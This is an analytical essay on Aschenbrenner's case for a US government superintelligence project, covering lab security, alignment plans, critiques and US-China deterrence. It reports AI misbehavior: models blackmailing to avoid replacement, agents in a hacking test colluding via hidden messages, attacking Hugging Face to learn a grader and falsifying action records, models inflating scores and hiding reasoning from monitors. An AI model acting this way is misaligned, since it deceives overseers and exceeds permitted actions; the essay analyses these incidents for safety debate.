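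A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for the sake of security falls behind its competitors, so each lab has a reason to wait. Aschenbrenner recognizes this, but binding security standards that slowed every American lab equally would remove the disadvantage without a merger. Thiergart suggests rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for labs that reach a high level of security.

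Vetting people protects secrets better than any server security, but the usual government process can take months or years. Gladstone proposes faster private background checks that the government would certify. Someone also has to decide what to do with good researchers who fail. A senior researcher told Gladstone that well over half of the researchers at the frontier labs were born abroad, many of them in China. The Chinese government sometimes threatens relatives at home to make people abroad cooperate, but the labs would lose much of their talent if they excluded everyone with family in China. Excluding them could also help China directly. In 1950 the US government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at Caltech whom it suspected of communism. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile program.

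Guarded data centers mainly protect model weights. Gladstone knew of several teams studying whether an existing center could be upgraded to the necessary standard, and their preliminary answer was no. New ones would take years to build and would also need protection against sabotage, because a lab that lost its secure site might have to move its work to a weaker one. Special forces veterans who inspected a $2 billion data center thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could shut it down for at least six months, though the weakness was cheap to fix.

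A better argument for state control is that strong security could make labs financially dependent on the government. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 framework, told AI Frontiers for *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody can extract its weights. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a lab could serve customers at all under level 5 security. A lab that had to keep its best models offline would lose much of its revenue, and the government might become its main customer and funder, leaving the company private mostly in name.

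This could happen, but a lab might still sell weaker models and guard only the strongest. The argument becomes stronger during an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner points out that labs would then run automated researchers on the large clusters that normally serve customers, and each cluster would need the same protection as the training site.

### What secrecy costs

Nevo thinks critics exaggerate how much level 5 security would disrupt a lab's work, because most people there don't need to read the weights and could work normally. This is true of protecting weights, but protecting ideas restricts many more people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that compartments especially hinder AI research, where people often combine ideas from different areas. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartments typical of secret government programs would reduce productivity too much.

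Strict security could also drive people away. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. Gladstone is more optimistic because it thinks many researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would accept a good deal of discomfort to work on it.

Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead built at 90% of full speed is better than no lead. He assumes that secrecy slows a lab by only a tenth, that it works, and that everything leaks without it. At a 10% slowdown, a lab would lose about five weeks of progress a year. If security slowed research by a third, labs would lose four months a year, more than the three months by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed in December 2026. A slowdown that large would be worthwhile only if secrecy slowed China even more.

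### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent for a secret government program, and its record of keeping secrets is mixed. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people. The scientists at its Los Alamos laboratory lived with their families behind fences and could not discuss their work at home, but historians have identified four Soviet spies there. The most important was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team. British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans accepted their judgment. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of it.

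Los Alamos was also less secretive internally than its outer security suggested. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, let scientists discuss their work across groups because he thought strict limits on sharing would delay the bomb. The spies benefited from this openness. An AI project would face the same choice between sharing information to work faster and restricting it to prevent theft.

The government's later record is no better. Aschenbrenner himself mentions that hackers stole 22 million security clearance files from the government. State control therefore does not guarantee protection from theft, although the Soviets might have learned even more from a private laboratory without guards or censors.

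In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without its spies, only two or three years after its actual first test in 1949. Even with the stolen design, it had to find uranium and build reactors. Similarly, a rival that stole algorithmic secrets would still need chips to use them. Stealing model weights would be more like stealing the bomb itself, a comparison Aschenbrenner also makes.

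Aschenbrenner's best example of successful secrecy predates the Manhattan Project. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. Walther Bothe in Germany made the same measurement, got it wrong and had no published result to check it against. Aschenbrenner says this led the Germans to choose heavy water instead, which doomed their bomb project. The historian Mark Walker disputes this. Another German physicist traced the error to impurities, and army officials still preferred heavy water because pure graphite was too expensive. Szilard and Fermi kept the secret voluntarily while working at a university. Secrecy was easier for them than for a modern lab, because they had one result to hide and only a few people knew it.

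### When rivals make the same discovery

Keeping a method secret helps only until a rival discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time this takes the method's shelf life and think it ranges from weeks to years. By their figures, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A secret method that halves the computing power needed for training is therefore equivalent to about eight months of ordinary progress. But if Chinese researchers would discover it themselves in four months, even perfect security would keep it from them only that long.

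Some important ideas have given AI labs only a short lead over competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and a description of its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Gladstone also credits DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made an earlier model more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published those too, so American labs could use them for free.

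In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. China did obtain comparable methods in that time, but at least partly through published research and its own discoveries, so better security would have helped less than he expected. Security could matter more in future if American labs make a discovery that is hard for outsiders to guess, or if automated research lets them make discoveries faster than others can reproduce them.

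Protecting weights remains useful even after a rival learns every method, because the rival still has to train its own model. It would also keep powerful models from groups that could never build one. Aschenbrenner interprets the RAND security scale to mean that a lab needs roughly level 3 to stop well-funded terrorists and level 4 to stop North Korea. Thiergart adds that labs will need strong security even if China catches up, because each country would then have more reason to sabotage the other's systems, and because the same security measures could delay an AI that tried to escape its developers' control.

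## Whether a lead over China buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China for safety as well as power. In the China essay of Situational Awareness, he writes that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to get alignment right. It might stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to test its systems, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. A country barely ahead would be overtaken if it did either.

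### What a lead can pay for

If its rival keeps working, a country with a two-year lead that pauses for six months is still 18 months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead ends up four months behind. In December 2026 the best American public models were about three months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is much closer to two months than to two years.

Four months matter far more during an intelligence explosion than before it. Aschenbrenner expects automated research to make progress ten times faster, so a rival that had automated its research would make as much progress in four months as labs normally make in 40. He estimates a rate of 5 OOMs a year, which gives about 1.7 OOMs in four months, or nearly 50 times the effective compute. A rival two years behind would not have automated its research yet, and would make only six months of ordinary progress during a six-month pause.

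A lab that works at half speed for a year loses six months of its lead, just as it would by stopping for six months. But the speed of automated research can also help the leader. If AI did alignment research ten times as fast as people do, a six-month pause would allow five years' worth of it. That is a good reason to save a pause for the intelligence explosion, if people can trust the AI's work.

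Even a two-year lead may be too short. Aschenbrenner writes in *IIIc. Superalignment* that developers will need extremely high confidence in their alignment methods before each further OOM. If they paused for six months before each of 5 OOMs, the pauses alone would take 30 months.

All this assumes that falling behind by a few months would be a disaster. Aschenbrenner's case that a lead of months decides wars is weak, and if he is wrong, the United States could pause without disaster even with a short lead. It could also do so if China is not racing. The value of a long lead for safety therefore depends on the military argument.

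It also depends on four assumptions about safety:

- People will notice the danger while they can still stop.
- A pause of a length they can afford will be long enough to deal with it.
- Whoever is in charge will choose to pause.
- Alignment is solvable on this schedule.

### Aschenbrenner's grounds for optimism

Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is unsolved but solvable. Training on human ratings, which labs now rely on, fails once the raters cannot tell good work from bad. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a language it had just invented, no human rater would know whether the code contained a back door. The failure could be serious in agents that learn by trial and error. An agent trained to make money may learn to commit fraud because fraud is sometimes profitable.

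In the first of his plan's two stages, researchers would align systems somewhat smarter than themselves using a mixture of partial methods. Judging work is easier than doing it. For example, a reviewer can assess in hours a paper that took months to write. An AI assistant could point a human reviewer to the one suspicious line in a million. Researchers might also build a lie detector from a model's internal activity, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.

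He is especially hopeful that good behavior on questions people can check will carry over to questions they can't. He helped run an experiment at OpenAI in which a small model supervised the training of a larger one. The larger model performed better than the small one, but not as well as it could have with good supervision.

In the second stage, millions of these trusted systems would work out how to align their much smarter successors. In case alignment fails, Aschenbrenner suggests that labs also keep the systems on isolated computers, have weaker but more trusted models watch them, and remove knowledge of biology and chemistry from their training. He admits that muddling through like this is "in some sense a terrible plan", but thinks it may be the only one available.

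Some later evidence supports his hopes for the first stage. Jan Leike, who co-led Aschenbrenner's team at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic, describes progress there in *Alignment is not solved*. In tests, Anthropic's models had sometimes acted against the people they worked for, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced. After fairly simple changes to training, this behavior fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models might only have learned to recognize tests, but when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less misaligned as well as less suspicious.

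Researchers have also become more optimistic because models learn from human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says this gives models a fairly good understanding of human values before any special training. But an AI can understand a value without acting on it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the British institute AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the good results on Anthropic's earlier tests did not carry over to every situation. Leike himself writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can understand what today's models produce.

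The second stage is harder to assess. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he suggests starting with research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs. AI could do much of this research and so help people automate the more conceptual work, which is harder to judge.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues against relying on AIs to do alignment research, because much of that research has no clear standard of success and human judgment about it is often systematically wrong. Honest AIs could therefore make errors that nobody notices, and people could combine even correct results into a much too confident assessment of safety. Developers might then release a dangerous system although no AI had tried to deceive them.

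Epoch AI's experiment on automated research gives this worry some support, because models in it inflated their scores by rerunning training. Epoch could catch this because it had the records and a human method to compare the results with. A lab that asked its AI whether a superintelligence was safe would have no such comparison.

### Rejecting the race altogether

Two days after the essays came out, Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *Response to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is probably 5 to 15 years away, that it could kill everyone, and that the labs do not take the danger seriously enough. But he disagrees that anyone can learn to control it in that time. He thinks a longer American lead would change only which country loses control, because "if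 anyone builds it, everyone dies". A colleague at MIRI writes in *Situational Awareness Summarized* that his response is typical of views there.

Bensinger thinks alignment might be realistic if superintelligence were 50 or 150 years away, and he wants research to continue. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's plan needs too many things to go right, and compares it to solving a combination lock with thirty digits. Researchers would have to make several major breakthroughs within a few years, in a field that has moved slowly. A large government bureaucracy would have to make the right technical decisions, even though many of its members would misunderstand the problem. And superintelligence would have to require so much computing power that the United States could keep others from building it.

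He proposes that the United States lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people. If governments are not ready for that, he thinks they should at least confine frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with the same rules for every country and no exceptions for governments. They could then stop development if they became convinced of the danger. He considers a ban more realistic than The Project because governments ban things all the time and do not have to solve alignment to do so.

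Aschenbrenner calls such a treaty "fanciful". He argues that arms control works when cheating gains a country little. The United States and the Soviet Union still had thousands of warheads each after their agreements of the 1980s, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by secretly building a few more. But if a lead of months in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could overwhelm the others. This argument also depends on the claim that a lead of months is decisive. If a short lead matters less, a country would gain less by cheating and a treaty would be more stable.

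The main disagreement is over how likely a careful leader is to lose control of its AI. One reader of Bensinger's post put Aschenbrenner's estimate of this danger at about 5% and MIRI's at about 90%. At 5%, a well-run American project might be safer than a treaty that China could break, but at 90%, even an unreliable treaty is better. The same reader doubted that more argument would bring the two sides together, because both estimates depend so much on prior beliefs.

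MIRI has not changed its position. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), Alana Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger ask readers to press their representatives for an international halt. They also quote a statement in which Anthropic supports keeping open the option of slowing or temporarily halting frontier development. Anthropic asks for much less than MIRI but shares the view that capabilities may outrun safety research.

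### Doubts that a government would spend its lead

Gideon Futerman also favors a moratorium, but his main objection to the plan would hold even if alignment were solvable. In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), he argues that a government that built a lead because it was afraid will not give up part of that lead.

Futerman relies on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who studied ten issues that people had presented as threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that the great powers usually failed to deal with such a threat when they treated it mainly as a matter of national security. Each government then concentrated on protecting itself from the others. They did better on the ozone hole, which they came closer to treating as a shared danger.

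This is a problem for Aschenbrenner because Washington will pay for The Project only if officials believe that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead. To pause, they would have to put that belief aside just when the technology was most powerful. They might not even know how far ahead they were. Futerman mentions the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans feared that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, although the United States actually had more.

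His other example is the Manhattan Project, which continued after it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. But the United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders didn't think they might lose control of the bomb itself. Leaders who feared losing control of superintelligence would have a selfish reason to stop, and Futerman grants that governments may behave differently if they see AI itself as the threat. The bomb's designers did calculate that an explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but that check took almost no time, whereas the one Aschenbrenner proposes could take six months.

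Aschenbrenner shares some of these doubts. In 2024 he wrote that no lab had shown much willingness "to make any costly tradeoffs to get safety right". He also expects the evidence to be ambiguous. He imagines researchers who have caught an AI misbehaving in a test and adjusted its training until the measurements looked good. They do not really understand what happened, and China is right behind them.

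### The Hugging Face break-in

Something like the misbehavior in that scene happened at OpenAI in July 2026, although the agents were far from superintelligent. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many found traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. Most of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They began leaving one another messages in the store.

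METR sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the test's automated grader to read the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained improperly, a check OpenAI had not included. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to learn how the grader worked. They ran their own code on its servers.

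The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. They also found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the records METR examined contained such falsified actions, all on a small scale.

The incident supports one of Aschenbrenner's hopes, because the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their chain of thought and METR could read their reasons for what they did. He had also expected that an AI breaking the law would know it was doing so, and that researchers could use the AI's knowledge to steer it. These agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. Researchers may therefore find bad behavior easier to detect than to prevent.

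It gives less reason to think that people will notice danger in time. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, when the company cut off the agents' access, and the agents then compromised more of OpenAI's systems. METR was not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, and it doesn't know why many of the agents stopped at once early on July 12.

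The investigation also suggests how much work a pause would involve. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings more than six weeks after the attack. They revised their account substantially each time OpenAI gave them more data. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI, which missed some of the falsified records. They did not try to find out how the behavior had arisen in training or how to correct it, which developers would have to do before they could safely continue. Nobody has shown that six months would be enough for that, though it might be.

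The agents were trying to pass a test, and in the cases METR saw, they falsified records to fool the automated grader rather than people. They had no evident plan to escape human control. The incident is therefore good evidence that AI agents will break rules and cooperate to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence for Bensinger's claim that superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Whether the labs would slow down

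Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some of them think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

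Her sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. Aschenbrenner expected people to lose the ability to read an AI's reasoning by the end of the intelligence explosion, but he was counting on them having it for the first AGIs. If Mills's sources are right, that ability is failing earlier than he expected.

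Outsiders can't test the unreleased models, and Mills does not name the people she spoke to. But her sources' fears show that people close to the technology see a danger. They doubt whether their executives will act on it, and several told her they expected profit to come before safety.

The companies have made some sacrifices since Aschenbrenner complained that none would. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. But it released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after Axios reported the delay. By then OpenAI had concluded that the model did have these abilities, and it initially limited the most powerful of them to trusted testers. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at the time, according to Axios'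 *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Holding back a release also falls short of the pause Aschenbrenner has in mind, because a lab can keep using the model internally. In August Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2 that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff nevertheless used it heavily for coding and producing data. An intelligence explosion would run on internal models like this one, so a lab could keep all its dangerous systems off the market and still be racing. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it had also delayed training a recent model to improve security, which is closer to a real pause.

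Competition between American labs makes a long pause unlikely. In the same month that OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. The two companies' best models are about equally capable, so either would fall behind the other if it stopped for six months, however far behind China was. Their leaders seem to recognize this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on the whole industry, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written in favor of pacing frontier development. The United States can use a lead over China for safety only if something slows all its leading labs together. The Project could do that, but so could a law that left the labs privately owned.

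## How China might respond to an American project

Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China partly so that the United States can end the race on its own terms. Situational Awareness proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would give up building its own superintelligence, and in return the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to accept because they would know they had lost.

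The plan works only if China waits until then, and a government that believed it was about to lose everything might not.

### The offer from strength

Aschenbrenner takes the nuclear nonproliferation system as his model. The United States offered to help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they did not build bombs, and it backed the arrangement with military power. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

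The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never disarmed America's main rival. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep theirs, including China and the Soviet Union, and Soviet diplomats helped write it. A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Washington proposed an international agency to control all dangerous nuclear work and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs, and tested one of its own three years later. Aschenbrenner could reply that a few dozen atomic bombs did not give the United States enough power to impose its terms, whereas superintelligence would.

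But the more power the United States had, the less China could trust its promise. If the United States could disarm China at will, it could also break the deal without China being able to punish it. The United States could make the promise more believable by giving China something that cannot be taken back, such as advanced missile defenses, but it would lose part of its new advantage. Aschenbrenner does not explain how he would solve this problem.

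### Breakout

Aschenbrenner objects to a treaty before an American victory because of the risk of breakout, which is greatest when an agreement leaves each side with few weapons or none. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 100 more, it gains almost nothing, because the other can still destroy it. If both have agreed to have none, the same 100 warheads let the cheater dictate terms. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the agreement to have none, since the first country to break it would have the only superintelligence. He adds that limits are unstable when technology is changing fast, and gives the naval treaties after the First World War as examples.

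He also argues that governments will take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only once they understand how powerful it is, and by then they will understand what they could gain by winning.

This is a strong argument against an agreement that rests on promises, but a weaker one against an agreement with good monitoring, because a cheater then gains only the time before the other side notices and restarts its own work. If both countries keep their chips and researchers, and the United States discovers a secret Chinese program after two months, China has a lead of roughly two months. That is disastrous only if a lead that short is enough to decide a war.

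It could be difficult to notice a government starting an intelligence explosion. A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to enrich uranium or make plutonium in special plants, but an intelligence explosion could start on chips that were serving ordinary customers the day before. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Some people, including Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which has a plan for an agreed delay, think this is manageable before either side has won.

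### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes a race self-defeating. They also assume that governments know about this advantage and care above all about survival. On these assumptions, an American project near completion would threaten to destroy China's nuclear deterrent and end its independence, so China would have strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

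It would not have to start an all-out war. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack data centers and chip factories with hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the United States would not respond with its whole arsenal. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. (Players in a war game don't risk their own cities, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.)

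China could also keep up by stealing American research, which would leave the United States with no lead. If the labs become secure enough to prevent theft, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. Securing the labs would also mean concentrating people and chips at a few sites, which are easier to hit.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

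- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have much less reason to race.
- The United States might hide its progress. They doubt it could, because the project's electricity use, supply chains and hiring would reveal it.
- China might expect to win. It would expect this only in a close race, in which neither side would have time for safety.

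The two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would therefore also give China the most to fear.

China's leaders could know about superintelligence and still underestimate it, and the evidence from 2026 is consistent with that. The argument is therefore too simple in treating awareness as all or nothing. If they did underestimate it, the United States might get far ahead before Beijing saw any reason to attack. But The Project would make this less likely, because Congress would find it hard to appropriate trillions of dollars for superintelligence without persuading China that the technology was decisive.

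History gives some reason to doubt that China would bomb American data centers. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not attack it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Countries whose nuclear sites have been bombed, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States has thousands. Unless Chinese leaders were nearly certain that the project would succeed and that Washington would use it against them, it would be safer to wait and hope that it failed. Sabotage that the Americans could not trace would also be much less risky than bombing.

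Aschenbrenner himself writes that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because each side will have a limited time to disable the other's clusters before it falls permanently behind. He wants to offer the deal partly to prevent a last desperate attack. He also worries about Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and which China claims as its own. He says it is as if most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

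Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that there will be a dangerous period. He wants the United States to get through it with a large lead, while Katzke and Futerman want both countries to avoid it. The period begins when China can see that it is losing and ends when the United States has weapons and defenses that make an attack pointless. China might have no time to act if superintelligence can protect itself within weeks, but the period could last for years if the United States first has to build factories, interceptors and drones.

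### The race as a game

A simple game shows why people who agree about the military stakes can give opposite advice. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The scores below are invented. Winning is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each averages 5. If both hold back, each gets 6. The American score comes first in each pair.

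| Winning is the best outcome | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| United States races | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Here the United States should race whatever China does. By racing, the United States gets 10 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep theirs. This is close to Aschenbrenner's view of an early treaty.

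If any race has a 50% chance of producing an AI that nobody can control, and that outcome is as bad for both countries as losing, the value of racing falls by half.

| Uncontrolled AI is a loss for both | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), but it still does better by racing if China races (2.5 rather than 0). Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Both countries want an agreement and neither wants to break it, but each will race if it expects the other to.

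The advice changes when the chance of losing control rises above 40%, because racing alone is then worth less than 6. At the 5% risk that one reader attributed to Aschenbrenner, racing alone is worth 9.5 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. At the 90% attributed to MIRI, it is worth 1. The threshold is lower if governments think an uncontrolled AI would be worse than defeat. If they scored that outcome at minus 10, the threshold would be 20%. A war over the project would also reduce the value of racing, so people who think alignment is easy might still favor holding back.

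Even in a trust dilemma, holding back is the better choice for the United States only if China is likely enough to hold back too. If the risk that superintelligence would be uncontrollable is 50%, the chance that China will hold back must be above about 71%. If the risk is 90%, a chance of about 9% is enough. Inspections are therefore most valuable to people with moderate fears about AI, while those who are almost certain that superintelligence would be uncontrollable should accept even a treaty that will probably fail.

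Katzke and Futerman illustrate the same problem with an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5% would reverse the decision, even if American leaders cared only about their own country. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

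Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide the necessary confidence because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the labs develop their most dangerous models alongside their commercial ones. The Project might make inspection easier if it moved the most advanced work to separate sites, but its secrecy would make it harder for China to find out what happened there.

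### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that rivals restrain each other through threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It would work in four steps:

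1. **Detection.** Each country spies on the other's AI projects by hacking the staff's messages and phones and by watching the buildings.
2. **Threat.** Each makes it known that it will disable any project that could give a rival total dominance or escape human control.
3. **Sabotage.** If a project goes ahead anyway, the rival begins secretly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It can then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.
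4. **Restraint.** Because each country expects its rival to wreck such a project, neither attempts one. Both have a reason to allow inspections, so that the other side does not attack ordinary AI services by mistake.

Hendrycks and his coauthors think this already describes the situation between the United States and China. They doubt that the United States could protect a large project, since it cannot currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles. Underground data centers would take three to five times as long to build and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still get inside, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

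"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It describes such a project as a desert compound that satellites could easily find, staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. It argues that China is unlikely to wait quietly for American orders, or to stand by while the United States risks losing control of the AI.

Mutual assured destruction rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. In MAIM, a country has to act before its rival succeeds, so it needs to know how close the rival is. Satellites can show a data center, but not what the chips are doing. An important advance might be a better algorithm, or an unreleased model that a lab uses for its own research. Hendrycks and his coauthors reply that spying on AI companies is easy, and that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough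 to spy on most of them. They also suggest, though they admit this is speculative, that AI inspectors could protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it was obeying the rules.

If "Superintelligence Strategy" is right about spying, its plan conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. He wants to keep Chinese spies out of the labs, but under MAIM China needs to see enough to know when it can safely leave a project alone. If China couldn't see inside the labs, fear could lead it to attack a project that was still years from success.

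There is also no obvious red line. Hendrycks and his coauthors are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from AI that helps human researchers. But labs are automating research gradually. AI may already have raised Anthropic's pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7, and nobody attacked the company over it. If the figure rose to two, then three, then five, each step might seem too small to justify sabotage until it was too late. Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to state in advance how they would respond at each stage and to use inspections to separate dangerous projects from acceptable ones. That would reduce misunderstandings, but the two countries would still have to agree on a measurement, which is much of the work of writing a treaty. In a 2025 commentary, David Abecassis of MIRI proposed changes that he thinks the scheme needs to meet the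 conditions for deterrence.

Sabotage might also start a war. To limit this danger, Hendrycks and his coauthors want countries to improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and to build data centers far from cities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. But if the sabotage is secret and engineers think a failed training run was an ordinary bug, they will fix it and try again, so the attack delays the project without deterring anyone. To deter the victim, the attacker has to reveal that it was responsible, or at least let the victim suspect it, and the victim may then retaliate. A lab with backups could also recover from many attacks within weeks, so China would have to keep attacking, probably several companies at once.

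MAIM therefore seems unlikely to be as stable as nuclear deterrence, but it could still upset Aschenbrenner's plan. If China could repeatedly set an American project back by a few months, the United States might never get the clear two-year lead it is supposed to have when it makes its offer. Pooling the labs in one project would give China fewer targets to attack.

### The talks of September and November 2026

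By late 2026, the American and Chinese governments were negotiating about AI, although neither had won the AI race. Their officials held a first dialogue about it during trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and he and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

Both governments put the September results in writing. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, including a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House published the same two commitments in a fact sheet. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology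 "super intelligence", but the English version of the Chinese list still calls it AI. The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

Other reported agreements depend more on what American officials said:

| Subject | Basis |
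|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Written lists from both governments, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written lists from both governments, September |
| Agreement on military crisis communication | Chinese written list, September; the two militaries still had to conclude it |
| Sharing methods for testing advanced models before release | Prepared speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November 10, describing what he expected |
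| Human involvement in major military decisions | Television interview with Bessent, November 20 |

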